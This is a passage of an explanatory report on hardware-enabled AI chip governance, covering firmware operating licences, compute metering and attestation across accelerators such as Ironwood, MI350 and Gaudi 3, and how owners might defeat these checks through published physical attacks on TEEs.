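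## Could existing hardware make a chip stop without a licence?

A location check can show an exporter that a chip has gone missing, but the chip keeps working for whoever has it. Under an operating licence, an authority such as a government agency signs a small file that allows one chip to do a set amount of work. The chip's firmware checks the file and counts the work. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner supplies a new file.

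CNAS proposes using such licences against owners who obtained chips in breach of export rules, or who refuse a legally required check on how they use them. US policy has since made the idea more relevant. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the US export control bureau began in January 2026 to review sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable accelerators to China case by case instead of presuming denial. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists "offline licensing", another name for the scheme, among the ways to enforce conditions on chip exports.

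The authority can't rely on sending the chip a command to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. If the chip instead needs regular licences to keep running, blocking messages only makes it stop sooner.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the scheme into a licence, a meter that measures use and a throttle that limits the chip. The paper, based on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, also notes a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, a programme through which customers buy licences that unlock certain functions of an Intel chip.

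### A licence for 1,000 hours

Petrie (2024) gives the most detailed design for existing chips in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. The design includes a meter that counts clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. He estimates that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months.

Suppose an authority wants to allow 1,000 hours of use on a chip that runs at 2 billion cycles per second. That is 3.6 million seconds, or 7.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles. The chip has the device number 4417 and has already used seven licences. The procedure would be as follows:

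1. The authority writes a file with the device number 4417, the licence number 8 and the allowance of 7.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles. It signs the file with its private key and sends it to the owner.
2. The owner loads the file. The chip's firmware contains the authority's public key and uses it to check the signature.
3. The firmware confirms that the device number matches the chip's own and that 8 is higher than the last licence number it recorded.
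4. It records the number 8 in permanent memory and only then adds the allowance to the meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip works. The owner can load licence 9 in advance, so that the chip switches to it without a break.
6. If the meter reaches zero and the chip has no unused licence, the firmware refuses all further computation.

The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can request licences by email and load them by hand.

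If the power fails after 400 hours, the meter loses its contents and the owner loses the remaining 600 hours. When the power returns, the owner needs licence 9, because the firmware has already recorded licence 8 as used. Petrie accepts this loss in his minimal design. The firmware has to record the licence number at the start, because otherwise an owner could cut the power after 999 hours and use the same licence again.

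### Counters that survive a power cut

To spare honest owners this loss, the firmware could save the remaining balance once an hour. But an owner who cut the power 59 minutes after each save could run the chip indefinitely without reducing the saved balance. The firmware can prevent this by deducting each hour in advance, although the owner then loses up to an hour in a power cut. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest a capacitor, which stores enough charge for the chip to save the exact balance as the power fails, but a chip without one would need new hardware.

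The balance also has to be stored in memory the owner can't rewrite. An owner could copy the contents of ordinary flash memory when the balance is 1,000 hours, then restore that copy when the balance runs low. Signing the record doesn't prevent this, because the old record also has a valid signature.

Fuses are safer because nobody can restore a burnt one. If the firmware burns one fuse per licence, a chip that runs continuously for five years would use 44 fuses with 1,000-hour licences and more than 1,800 with daily ones. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits, which would probably be enough for 1,000-hour licences but not for daily ones.

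A chip with no suitable memory could generate a random number each time it starts and accept only a licence that contains that number. The number changes with each restart, so an old licence would no longer work, and the owner would have to contact the authority every time.

A usage meter also doesn't limit how long an owner can keep unused licences. Ten licences of 1,000 hours would run a chip for almost 14 months after the authority stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes issuing new licences only after attestation shows that the chip has used the old ones. Licences could instead expire on a fixed date, but the chip would then need a clock that keeps running when the server is off and that the owner can't turn back.

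### What the hardware has to provide

Each hardware requirement blocks a way of cheating:

- Secure boot stops the owner from installing firmware without the licence check.
- Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an official release that predates the check.
- A permanent device number stops one licence from unlocking thousands of chips.
- A counter or clock that only moves forward stops the owner from reusing a licence. The random-number method can replace it.
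- A throttle that the owner can't disable makes the chip obey the result.

The licence check needs only a device number, which can be public. The secret device identity key matters for attestation, which Petrie rates as less important than secure boot. For chips already sold, attestation may matter just as much, because without it the authority has to take the owner's word that a chip has the new firmware and can't be rolled back to the old version.

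The meter also needs protection. AI chips already have performance counters, but O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset them. Firmware would have to keep its own count or stop users from resetting the counters.

Rollback protection works only if somebody raises the minimum version number in the fuses. If version 12 introduces the licence check and the minimum stays at 11, the owner can go back to version 11. Similarly, if version 13 has a flaw that lets owners skip the check, any chip whose minimum is 13 or lower can keep running version 13, even after the manufacturer releases version 14.

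AMD's documents give mixed evidence on whether its GPUs block older firmware. AMD (2026), a user guide for its firmware tool, explains how a server's administrator can return Instinct GPUs to their factory firmware with one command for each type of firmware. The guide covers the MI50, MI100, MI210, MI250 and MI350. If AMD added a licence check without blocking older releases, owners of these GPUs could remove it in minutes. Yet the MI350X blocked at least some downgrades in 2025. AMD may block only certain releases, or only updates installed in a certain way.

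AMD listed the "SecurityVersion" field for one MI350X configuration component as 0 in October 2025, and it was still 0 in the notes AMD published in May 2026. If this is the number used to block old versions of the component, AMD had not raised it.

AMD uses stricter protection elsewhere. The blogger nobuto-m found that a laptop with an AMD processor refused older firmware even with the laptop's own downgrade protection turned off (*No, you can't downgrade T14 Gen 3 AMD's UEFI BIOS*).

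### Which chips have the necessary parts?

Petrie cites only Nvidia's H100 as a chip with documented secure boot and rollback protection. The table applies his test to other vendors' chips. "Documented" means the vendor describes the feature, "plausible" means other documented features suggest the chip has it, and "unknown" means public documents don't show whether it does.

| Accelerator | Secure boot | Rollback protection | Device identity | Forward-only counter | Throttle |
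|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | Documented | Plausible | Documented | Unknown | Plausible |
| AWS Trainium2 | Unknown for the chip | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Plausible, through the server |
| AMD MI350 series | Documented | Documented in part | Documented, probably for the board | Plausible | Plausible |
| AMD MI455X | Documented | Plausible | Documented | Unknown | Plausible |
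| Huawei Ascend 910A | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Unknown | Shown in a prototype |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | Documented | Documented | Unknown | Plausible | Plausible |

Microsoft's Maia and the machines from Cerebras and Groq would be unknown in almost every column.

No vendor documents a counter meant for licences. The "plausible" entries rest on the inference that a chip that rejects old firmware must have permanent memory to store the minimum version, which Petrie also infers for the H100. Gaudi 3 has fuses for this, but Intel doesn't specify how many are unused. On the MI350, the memory may be in a security chip on the baseboard.

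The throttle is probably the easiest part, since firmware that hands work to the cores can also withhold it. Huawei's GuardAIn prototype, which blocks a model from running if the task list fails its check, comes close to demonstrating this. A licence check would need to block work in a similar way, but under a different condition.

On this evidence, Gaudi 3 and AMD's newer GPUs are the best candidates for a licence delivered by firmware. Owners would still have to install the firmware update, and Petrie suggests making this a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Intel currently leaves raising the minimum firmware version to Gaudi's administrator, so a licensing authority would need proof that the administrator had raised it.

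### Where to put the check

A licence check in the accelerator's own firmware stays with the chip when the owner moves it to another server, so the owner has to defeat the check on the chip itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to replace the firmware and disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. A chip without defences against this then accepts the replacement firmware.

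Server hardware could enforce a licence even if the accelerator had no security features. The Nitro Security Chip already keeps the host processors in reset until AWS's checks pass, and AWS could make a valid licence one of those checks. A Trainium chip gets its programs and data from the host, so it would receive no new work if the host were stopped. A start-up check doesn't affect a server that stays on, so the Nitro Controller would also have to recheck the licence during operation and be able to halt the machine.

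The owner could get round this check by moving the Trainium boards to a server without Nitro, if they could make them work there. Controls in other server parts have a similar weakness. Petrie and Aarne favour adding new controls to network cards and plug-in management modules, because data centres can replace these parts without replacing the accelerator, but that also makes it easier for an owner to remove the controls. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to refuse to work without a signed message from the right server part, so it would still need secure firmware.

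A licence can also control the use of a model rather than a chip. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the start-up Mithril Security showed how the security module of an Intel processor could restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to Fist (2024). A chip owner without permission could not use that model but could still run others on the same accelerators.

The easiest place to add a check is the operator's central software. Google's Borg Prime already issues credentials only to approved programs, and Google could also require a licence. It could then refuse a particular customer or job while the rest of the fleet kept working. Customers who rent TPUs could not remove the check, but Google could do so by changing its software, and the check would not apply to a TPU outside Google's network. It therefore suits a government that trusts the cloud company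 but worries about the company's customers.

### The case against operating licences

Requiring a licence adds new ways for a working chip to stop. If the authority loses its private keys, no chip can get another licence. Chips could also stop by mistake. If each did so once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 would have five or six stops a day, and each stop could interrupt a training run spread over many chips.

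Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, answers the first worry with encrypted backups of the keys in several places. For broken network connections, he suggests licences that last for days, and other routes such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. A data centre with 1,000 hours left on its licence could work for almost six weeks without contact. But the authority would have to wait just as long to stop an owner who broke the rules, so it couldn't use such long licences to stop chips in an emergency.

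A government could also abuse the power to refuse licences, using it to put pressure on an ally or to favour one company over another. Petrie and colleagues propose sharing the power among several states. For example, if three governments hold keys and a licence needs any two signatures, no government acting alone can shut down a chip or keep one running. They also suggest allowing a baseline of computation without a licence, such as work on small clusters or with models that authorities have already approved.

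On existing chips, the manufacturer could bypass shared signatures because it signs the firmware that contains the governments' public keys. It could release a version with different keys or no licence check, and a government with authority over the manufacturer could order it to do so. The baseline would also be difficult to implement, because a chip would have to verify how many other chips it is working with and how much data leaves the cluster.

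Customers may not want a chip that stops without a licence. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, with which the US National Security Agency wanted to give government agencies access to voice messages. Worries about privacy and flaws in the technology kept it from wide use. Unlike the Clipper chip, an operating licence need not reveal anything about what the chip computes. Still, some supporters of other chip controls distance themselves from operating licences. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that the location checks it supports "could not affect chip operation".

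Supporters reply that owners would get something in return, because a stolen chip would soon be useless to the thief and a manufacturer might be allowed to sell to customers whom export rules now exclude. CNAS (2024) points to Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that allows only legitimate firmware on a device and so helps to deter theft. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an iPhone doesn't depend on a foreign government renewing its licence. A buyer with a choice has good reason to pick a chip that needs no licence, unless the licensed chip is much better or cheaper.

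### Stronger designs that need new hardware

One successful attack on the start-up check can unlock a chip that relies on a firmware licence. Petrie's 2025 design removes this weakness by spreading thousands of small security blocks through the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as passing data left or right, and performs it only while it has a valid licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up only about 0.5 per cent of a chip like the H100. Existing chips can't use this design because nobody can add the circuits to a finished chip.

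A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), would seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a second, openly documented "guarantee processor" that monitors everything entering or leaving the chip. This processor could enforce licences and more detailed rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model. If someone opened the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip. The guarantee processor could also stop the chip unless the owner installed an update every few months, so owners couldn't keep running old firmware.

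FlexHEGs would also need new silicon, although some versions would work with existing accelerators. A data centre could replace a network card with one that contains a guarantee processor, or plug the processor into a spare PCIe slot. However, an owner could separate these parts from the accelerator more easily than circuits built into the accelerator chip.

Building the hardware into new accelerators would be more secure but slower. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once manufacturers start work, it would take one to four years to change all the leading designs and a further 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. A firmware licence could arrive within a year by Petrie's estimate, but only on chips whose manufacturers agree to sign it.

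## Could these chips report how much they computed, and on what?

An operating licence relies on a meter to stop a chip, but a regulator may want only the meter's reading. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers). Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to check the amount of computation a developer reports.

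A chip with an identity key could sign three different statements about its work:

- that it started with approved software
- that it performed a certain amount of arithmetic
- that it ran a particular training job, with particular code and data

Existing attestation mostly supports the statement about start-up. To sign a count of its arithmetic, a chip also needs a counter that its owner can't alter. A statement about a training job needs evidence of what passed through every participating chip, often over several weeks.

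### What a boot hash leaves out

After an accelerator boots, the host sends it the model's weights, the training data and many kernels (small programs that each perform one step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers). The boot measurements cover none of these. Approved firmware runs whatever the host sends, so of two chips with identical, correct hashes, one could be training a weather forecaster and the other a model that a treaty forbids.

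An operator can narrow this gap by fixing more of the software in advance. The host could boot from a read-only image that contains the driver, the training program and a logging tool, and that cannot start any other software. The host's attestation would then also cover the training program, which is possible with AWS's attestable images. The training data are too large for the image and change from run to run, so the logging tool would hash each file before the training program reads it and add the hash to a signed log.

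Petrie and Aarne describe a similar scheme that the company EQTY Lab was developing in 2025. The host processor and the GPU use hardware keys to sign a record of the software loaded at the start. They also sign a temporary key, which signs all code and data loaded later. An auditor who receives the software, the data and the full logs can check them against the signatures.

The auditor has to see everything, and few developers would allow a foreign government to do that. Another limit, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), is that most confidential computing still runs on ordinary processors. On a Trainium machine, for example, such a log would show what the host sent to the accelerator, but the accelerator has no documented way to confirm it.

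A developer can also boot a different image for work it doesn't want to report, so the signed log can prove that a declared job ran but not that it was the only one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests several ways to expose missing records. A chip could keep a permanent count of the job certificates it has signed, so the verifier would notice a missing one. It could pause after each certificate until the verifier confirms receipt. Or each certificate could record how many chip-hours the job took, so that a hidden job would leave a gap in the total.

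### How far do hours and operations get a regulator?

The total amount of arithmetic depends on four numbers:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Google's largest Ironwood system, called a pod, has 9,216 chips. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy report a peak speed of 4,614 teraFLOPS (4.614 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) per chip. The pod therefore peaks at 42.5 exaFLOPS (4.25 × 10¹⁹ operations per second), or at most 3.67 × 10²⁴ operations a day.

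Real jobs fall short of the peak because the cores spend time waiting for data. At 40 per cent utilisation, the pod performs about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. It passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ within a week and reaches 10²⁶ in about 68 days.

The peak speed also depends on the number format, and Google's figure is for 8-bit numbers. Developers also train with 16-bit numbers, which accelerators typically process about half as fast. The slides give no 16-bit speed for Ironwood, so the last column of the table assumes half the 8-bit speed.

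| Utilisation | Days to reach 10²⁶ with 8-bit numbers | Days to reach 10²⁶ with 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,722 | 5,444 |
| 20% | 136 | 272 |
| 40% | 68 | 136 |
| 60% | 45 | 91 |
| 90% | 30 | 60 |

The range is realistic. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, hardware and software.

A verifier can therefore use a signed record of hours in use to calculate the most a chip could have computed, but can learn little from it about how much the chip actually computed. Even at full speed, 10²⁶ operations take 6.02 million chip-hours on Ironwood, or 27 days on the whole pod. If a developer's records add up to 5 million chip-hours, those chips cannot have reached 10²⁶, however efficient the software was. If the records add up to 15 million, the developer may have used the chips to train a very large model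 or to answer users' questions for months at low utilisation. The calculated maximum is correct only if the manufacturer has stated the peak speed correctly, which a verifier could test by comparing the chip with a known one.

To learn more from the hours, a verifier can compare them with the jobs the developer has declared. Baker and colleagues give this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

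Suppose a developer honestly declares a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which used the pod for 68 days at 40 per cent utilisation, or 15.05 million chip-hours. The verifier doesn't know the true utilisation and assumes that a competent developer would reach 50 per cent. By the formula, the run should then have needed only 12.04 million chip-hours. The other 3.01 million would be enough for 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the EU threshold, so the honest developer looks suspicious. If the verifier instead assumes 40 per cent, a developer who secretly reaches 50 per cent can hide a job of that size.

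Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers base the assumption on what similar jobs have achieved and, if necessary, help honest developers to reach it.

Counting operations directly avoids having to guess the utilisation, but the count still needs interpreting. During training, chips often repeat calculations because storing every intermediate result would take too much memory. If repeated calculations add a third, a job that needs 10²⁶ operations is counted as 1.33 × 10²⁶. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer could pass off illicit work as repeated calculation. A regulation would have to specify whether repeated operations count, and whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

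### Who can read the counters?

Some accelerators already count their arithmetic, because programmers need the numbers to speed up their software. AMD's *MI300 and MI200 Series performance counters and metrics* lists separate counters for matrix operations in several number formats. Each counts in units of 512 operations, so a reading of 2 × 10¹² means about 10¹⁵. Another counter records how long the matrix circuits have been busy.

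AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*, a guide to the figures its profiling software calculates, notes that some Instinct GPUs lack some of the operation counters. The figure for 8-bit floating-point operations, for example, is available only on the MI300 series and later. AMD also counts the arithmetic done by its vector circuits separately, so a meter that read only the matrix counters would miss this arithmetic.

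The documented way to read these counters is AMD's profiling software, which runs on the host. An owner who controls the host can change the reading before passing it on. A TEE on the host could sign the reading to prevent later changes, but the reading would still be only as reliable as the driver and GPU firmware that supplied it.

In a more trustworthy meter, the accelerator's own firmware would read the counters regularly and add the results to a running total that the host can't change. The root of trust would then sign the total together with the verifier's nonce. It is unclear whether the root of trust in any AMD GPU can get the readings without going through the host. In the MI350 series, the root of trust is probably outside the GPU, so the GPU's firmware would have to send the total to the root of trust over a protected connection.

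Whether AMD could add a signed meter without new silicon depends on what can read the counters. If firmware protected by secure boot can read them and pass the total to the root of trust, AMD could add the meter in an update. If only the host can read them, an update would produce only a signed report from the host.

| Type of meter | What has to change | What the verifier has to trust | New silicon? |
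|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in use, recorded by the server or the operator | Server firmware or billing software | The operator, or the server's maker | No |
| Counters read by the host and signed in its TEE | Host software | The host's TEE, the driver and the accelerator's firmware | No |
| Counters read and signed in the accelerator | Accelerator firmware | The accelerator's root of trust and firmware | No, if the root of trust can get the readings |
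| Purpose-built meter | Chip design | The new circuit | Yes |

Google's slides place Ironwood's root of trust in the management part of the chip, together with power management. Circuits that manage power usually need some measure of how hard the chip is working, so the root of trust may be close to useful data. The slides don't show whether it can read that data.

Chip-hours are much easier to report. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record them, along with the type of accelerator, the network layout and power use, partly for billing. Google and AWS could therefore report the hours of rented TPUs and Trainium chips without changing the hardware. AWS could perhaps also have the Nitro Controller sign the hours for each server. But a cloud company's records don't cover chips on other companies' premises, and a developer can split a job among several clouds to keep each part small.

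Ansari compares existing counters with two designs that need new hardware: Petrie's thousands of small security blocks and the flexHEG guarantee processor. He considers existing counters the cheapest option but the weakest against a determined owner, because they were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces. He would use them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and keep guarantee processors for international verification.

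### Proving which job a chip ran

Even a perfect meter can't distinguish two jobs that need the same amount of arithmetic. Baker and colleagues propose a certificate for each job. When the developer loads a job, it declares whether the job trains a model or runs a finished one, and where the weights and data will be in memory. Trusted software on the machine compares this declaration with the code and what happens in memory, then signs the result.

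The comparison is difficult because the developer can disguise the job, for example by hiding the trained weights inside output that looks harmless. The software can look for patterns that are hard to avoid. In training, for instance, the chips regularly combine their corrections to the weights, and the main output is the weights. Baker and colleagues still list reliable checks of this kind as an open research problem.

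Another approach is to check the training afterwards. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes that a chip's firmware occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The chip can keep only a hash of each snapshot, while the developer stores the full weights. An inspector later asks for the snapshots, the code and the data, and reruns parts of the training to check whether one snapshot leads to the next.

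Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments between snapshots and the developer has falsified 50 of them. An inspector who repeats 60 segments chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment, and uses 6 per cent of the original run's computation. But if the developer instead joins two genuine runs and presents them as one, only the segment at the join is false, and the inspector's 60 segments have a 6 per cent chance of including it.

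Inspectors therefore also need tests that take little enough computation to run on every segment. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for sudden jumps in the weights, and checking whether each snapshot has memorised the data the model supposedly saw most recently. Inspectors also have to examine the code, because a rigged program could copy finished weights out of the "training data" instead of calculating them.

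Firmware could take snapshots on existing chips if it can read the accelerator's memory and the owner can't replace the firmware. Huawei's GuardAIn prototype suggests that firmware can inspect a workload closely, since its task attestation checks each program before an Ascend chip runs it. Checking the snapshots is harder. Ansari describes the current methods as heuristic and not yet provably secure, so someone may find a way to fake a run without any of the tests detecting it.

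### From one chip to a whole pod

A verifier who receives 9,216 valid attestations from a pod learns that 9,216 genuine chips started correctly. The attestations don't show that these chips worked on the same job, or that no others took part. An owner could connect extra chips that run unapproved firmware and leave their share of the work out of the record. Baker and colleagues suggest that the lead host processor could record every chip's identity in the job's certificate, or that each chip could check the others' certificates before exchanging data with them.

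Petrie and Aarne describe a way to bind chips together with encryption. They designed it for guarantee processors, but the steps would be similar for accelerators with suitable security hardware:

1. The developer declares which chips will send data to which.
2. Each chip looks up the public keys of the chips it will send data to. The keys come from a local list or from a governance service, which can record the request or refuse it.
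3. Each chip generates a random session key and encrypts a copy for every approved recipient.
4. The recipients decrypt the key and use it to decrypt all data from that sender.

A chip that isn't on the list can't read the traffic. The scheme needs only one session key per sender, or 9,216 for the pod, whereas giving every pair of chips its own key would take more than 42 million. But an attacker who breaks into one recipient can forge data from every chip that sends to it.

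The encryption also has to keep up with the links. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's links to other GPUs, at 900 gigabytes per second and about 75 operations per byte, would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. The same calculation for Ironwood's 1.2 terabytes per second gives about 2 per cent. Dedicated circuits could handle this load, but a TPU's matrix circuits are made for multiplication, not encryption. AMD documents encrypted links for the MI455X, and Nvidia for Blackwell. On a chip without dedicated encryption circuits, firmware might still authenticate a random sample of the data, which would reveal some tampering but wouldn't keep the data secret.

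Adding up operations across chips is also difficult because some can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip keeps only one total, B reports 3,000 operations and A adds these to its own 2,000 to get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having every chip keep a log with a separate entry for each chip whose work has contributed to its data. Chips send the log with their data, and the recipient keeps the higher of the two figures for each entry. Chip A then has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. At about 28 bytes per entry, the log for an Ironwood pod would take roughly 260 kilobytes.

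The method also exposes a developer who presents one large training run as several unrelated small ones, because the log follows the data from chip to chip. But it works only if chips exchange distinct messages that can carry a log. Ironwood chips can address one another's memory directly, so Google would need another way to record which chips had contributed.

A developer could also reset the count to zero by saving the results of one run and loading them into the next as "training data". Petrie and colleagues describe this as an open but probably solvable problem. One proposal is to admit large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has examined the data or saw its hash some months earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take at least 30 months.

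### How mature are these methods?

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, sorts 20 ways of using hardware for governance into four levels of maturity: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. He puts on-chip metering, workload attestation with TEEs and proof of training at the research level, which he defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes. The methods he considers deployable include cloud companies' records, power monitoring and physical inspection.

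He finds that the methods a treaty would need most are among the least mature. But he based the ratings on his own judgement of published work, not on a survey of engineers. Where sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious view. He also gives on-chip metering a single rating, although adapting existing counters should take much less work than building new circuits. A signed meter for a cooperative cloud company may therefore be closer to ready than he rated it.

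Nvidia's Blackwell generation supports confidential computing for jobs spread over several GPUs, as Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight B200 chips showed. This makes one of Ansari's reasons for giving workload attestation a low rating out of date, since he says, citing Petrie and colleagues, that such jobs are not yet supported. But the largest models are trained on thousands of chips, so his broader doubt about attesting a whole training run remains reasonable.

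### Measuring the cluster from outside

Some accelerators have no documented way to sign anything. Verifiers could attach their own instruments to clusters of these chips without changing the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues consider power meters and network taps, which copy some of the data passing between machines. A tap on a link that carries 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only samples.

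*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre's clusters connect to the outside world, which avoids having to trust or instrument each accelerator. The recordings are raw evidence of how the cluster was used, and a verifier must then compare them with the declared jobs. The method doesn't address chips hidden elsewhere.

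Power use can also help to identify training. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using power, network traffic and chip activity. Nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who tries to disguise a job. Large training runs can make a data centre's power use swing by megawatts within seconds, and according to Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, Ironwood has hardware and software features that smooth out these swings. Google added them to manage its power supply, but they could also make training harder to recognise from a power meter.

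## Would these protections hold against the chip's owner, and who would check them?

A location check, an operating licence or a usage report is of little use if the chip's owner can falsify it. Chipmakers designed the underlying hardware for customers who distrust the staff and software of the company running the machine, whereas governance requires protection against the chip's owner. O'Gara and colleagues point out that once a chip monitors its user for rule violations, that user may become an attacker. The user has physical access to the chip, may be a state, and can spend years on the attack.

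### Two different attackers

| | Confidential computing | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A dishonest employee of the operator, or an intruder in its software | The chip's owner, perhaps with a state's help |
| Access | Control of the host's software, but little time alone with the hardware | Control of the software, the building and the chip |
| Budget | Limited by the value of the customer's data and the risk of discovery | Up to that of a state laboratory |
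| What one success yields | One customer's data or model | A false report or an unlicensed chip, or a whole fleet if the attack is easy to repeat |

Ansari groups possible attackers by their resources. A company that wants to escape a licence or a reporting duty will mostly look for flaws in firmware and software, and properly enforced secure boot is a fair defence against that. A well-funded group in a permissive country can also buy equipment to infer a chip's secrets or make it skip a check. A state can open chips in a specialised laboratory and alter their circuits. It could also plant a back door at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

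Accelerator makers document little defence against physical attacks of this kind. Ansari quotes a report by the research organisation RAND saying that the Nvidia H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, many AI chips can already sign messages, but it is unclear how well this would withstand an attacker, so secure signing could require new chips.

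AMD sells stronger physical protection as a separate product. In November 2026 it announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* describes them as designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. AMD makes no such claim in its documents for the Instinct GPUs.

### What physical attacks achieved in 2025 and 2026

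Several research teams have shown that a person with physical access to a server can defeat the TEEs of current Intel and AMD processors. Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed the best-known attack, TEE.fail, in October 2025. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk.

TEE.fail exposed secrets in protected memory, including the keys that sign attestations on Intel processors. The researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for blockchain researchers. Some summaries say the attack also yields AMD's attestation keys, but *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) gives only Intel's designs as examples of TEEs that expose the signing key.

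The attack also affects Nvidia's confidential GPUs. A verifier checking such a machine needs signed statements from both the host processor and the GPU (Asad and Grunseid). An attacker with keys stolen from the host can run AI workloads without any TEE protection, according to The Hacker News (2025), and doesn't need to extract a key from the GPU.

A later attack costs even less. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts worth $159, excluding research and assembly. After one brief visit to a server, an attacker can interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors, and can forge attestations on Intel's. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a dishonest technician might make the visit or a government might compel access, but a chip's owner already has physical access.

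Some attacks don't require physical access to the hardware. *Mior* (2026) describes a flaw in AMD's SEV-SNP that let malicious host software read protected memory and forge valid attestations.

SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD responded to the TEE.fail attack by saying that their products are not meant to stop attackers with physical access. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position on two earlier attacks. According to SC Media, neither company plans to issue a fix. Sakurai explains that a real fix would require changes to the memory encryption hardware, so firmware cannot repair the processors already in use.

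Both companies' position is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the makers of server processors gave up some resistance to physical attacks to protect terabytes of memory with little loss of speed. Customers therefore have to trust the cloud company to guard the hardware. In governance, however, that company may be the attacker. Researchers often exclude physical attacks too. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of large AI models, does not cover them, including swapping one GPU for another.

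These studies tested attacks on server processors, so they don't show that anyone can extract a key from a TPU, an Instinct GPU or an Ascend chip. The roots of trust in Ironwood and the MI455X are on the accelerator, where an attack on the host's memory can't reach them. But TPU 8tx relies on an AMD host to check its TPUs, and a usage log signed only in the host's TEE is no more reliable than that TEE. A regulator that suspects the owner should give more weight to a signature from the accelerator than to one from the host.

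### What one stolen key is worth

A signature identifies a chip only if no other device has the same key. If an owner copies a chip's key to an ordinary computer, that computer can impersonate the chip, report approved firmware and sign false usage totals. Meanwhile, the real chip can run elsewhere without restrictions.

How long this lasts depends on which secret the owner extracted. DICE derives keys from the device secret and a hash of the first-stage firmware. If only a derived key leaks, changing that firmware produces new keys, and verifiers can refuse the old ones. If the device secret leaks, the owner can also calculate the keys for every later version, because the firmware hash isn't secret. Verifiers then have to stop accepting the chip.

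To revoke a certificate, the manufacturer or another authority adds it to a published list, and verifiers reject any signature that depends on it. If every chip has its own secret, revoking one chip does not affect the others.

But someone has to notice the theft before the key can be revoked. A copied key is easy to spot if the same chip seems to reply from two continents at once or reports 30 hours of work in a day. An owner who uses only one copy and keeps the real chip offline avoids both signs. A hardware fingerprint could be a second check, if researchers can make one reliable enough. Revocation also can't correct false reports a verifier has already accepted.

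An owner hiding 10,000 missing chips would need 10,000 keys, because the verifier expects that many different chips to reply. Ansari argues that laboratory attacks on individual chips don't scale to these numbers. If one laboratory needed a week per chip, the job would take 192 years. But according to the forum post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. If an attack on accelerators were that quick, ten technicians could process 10,000 chips in 250 hours each, or a little over six working weeks. Ansari's argument therefore depends on the attack remaining slow and expensive.

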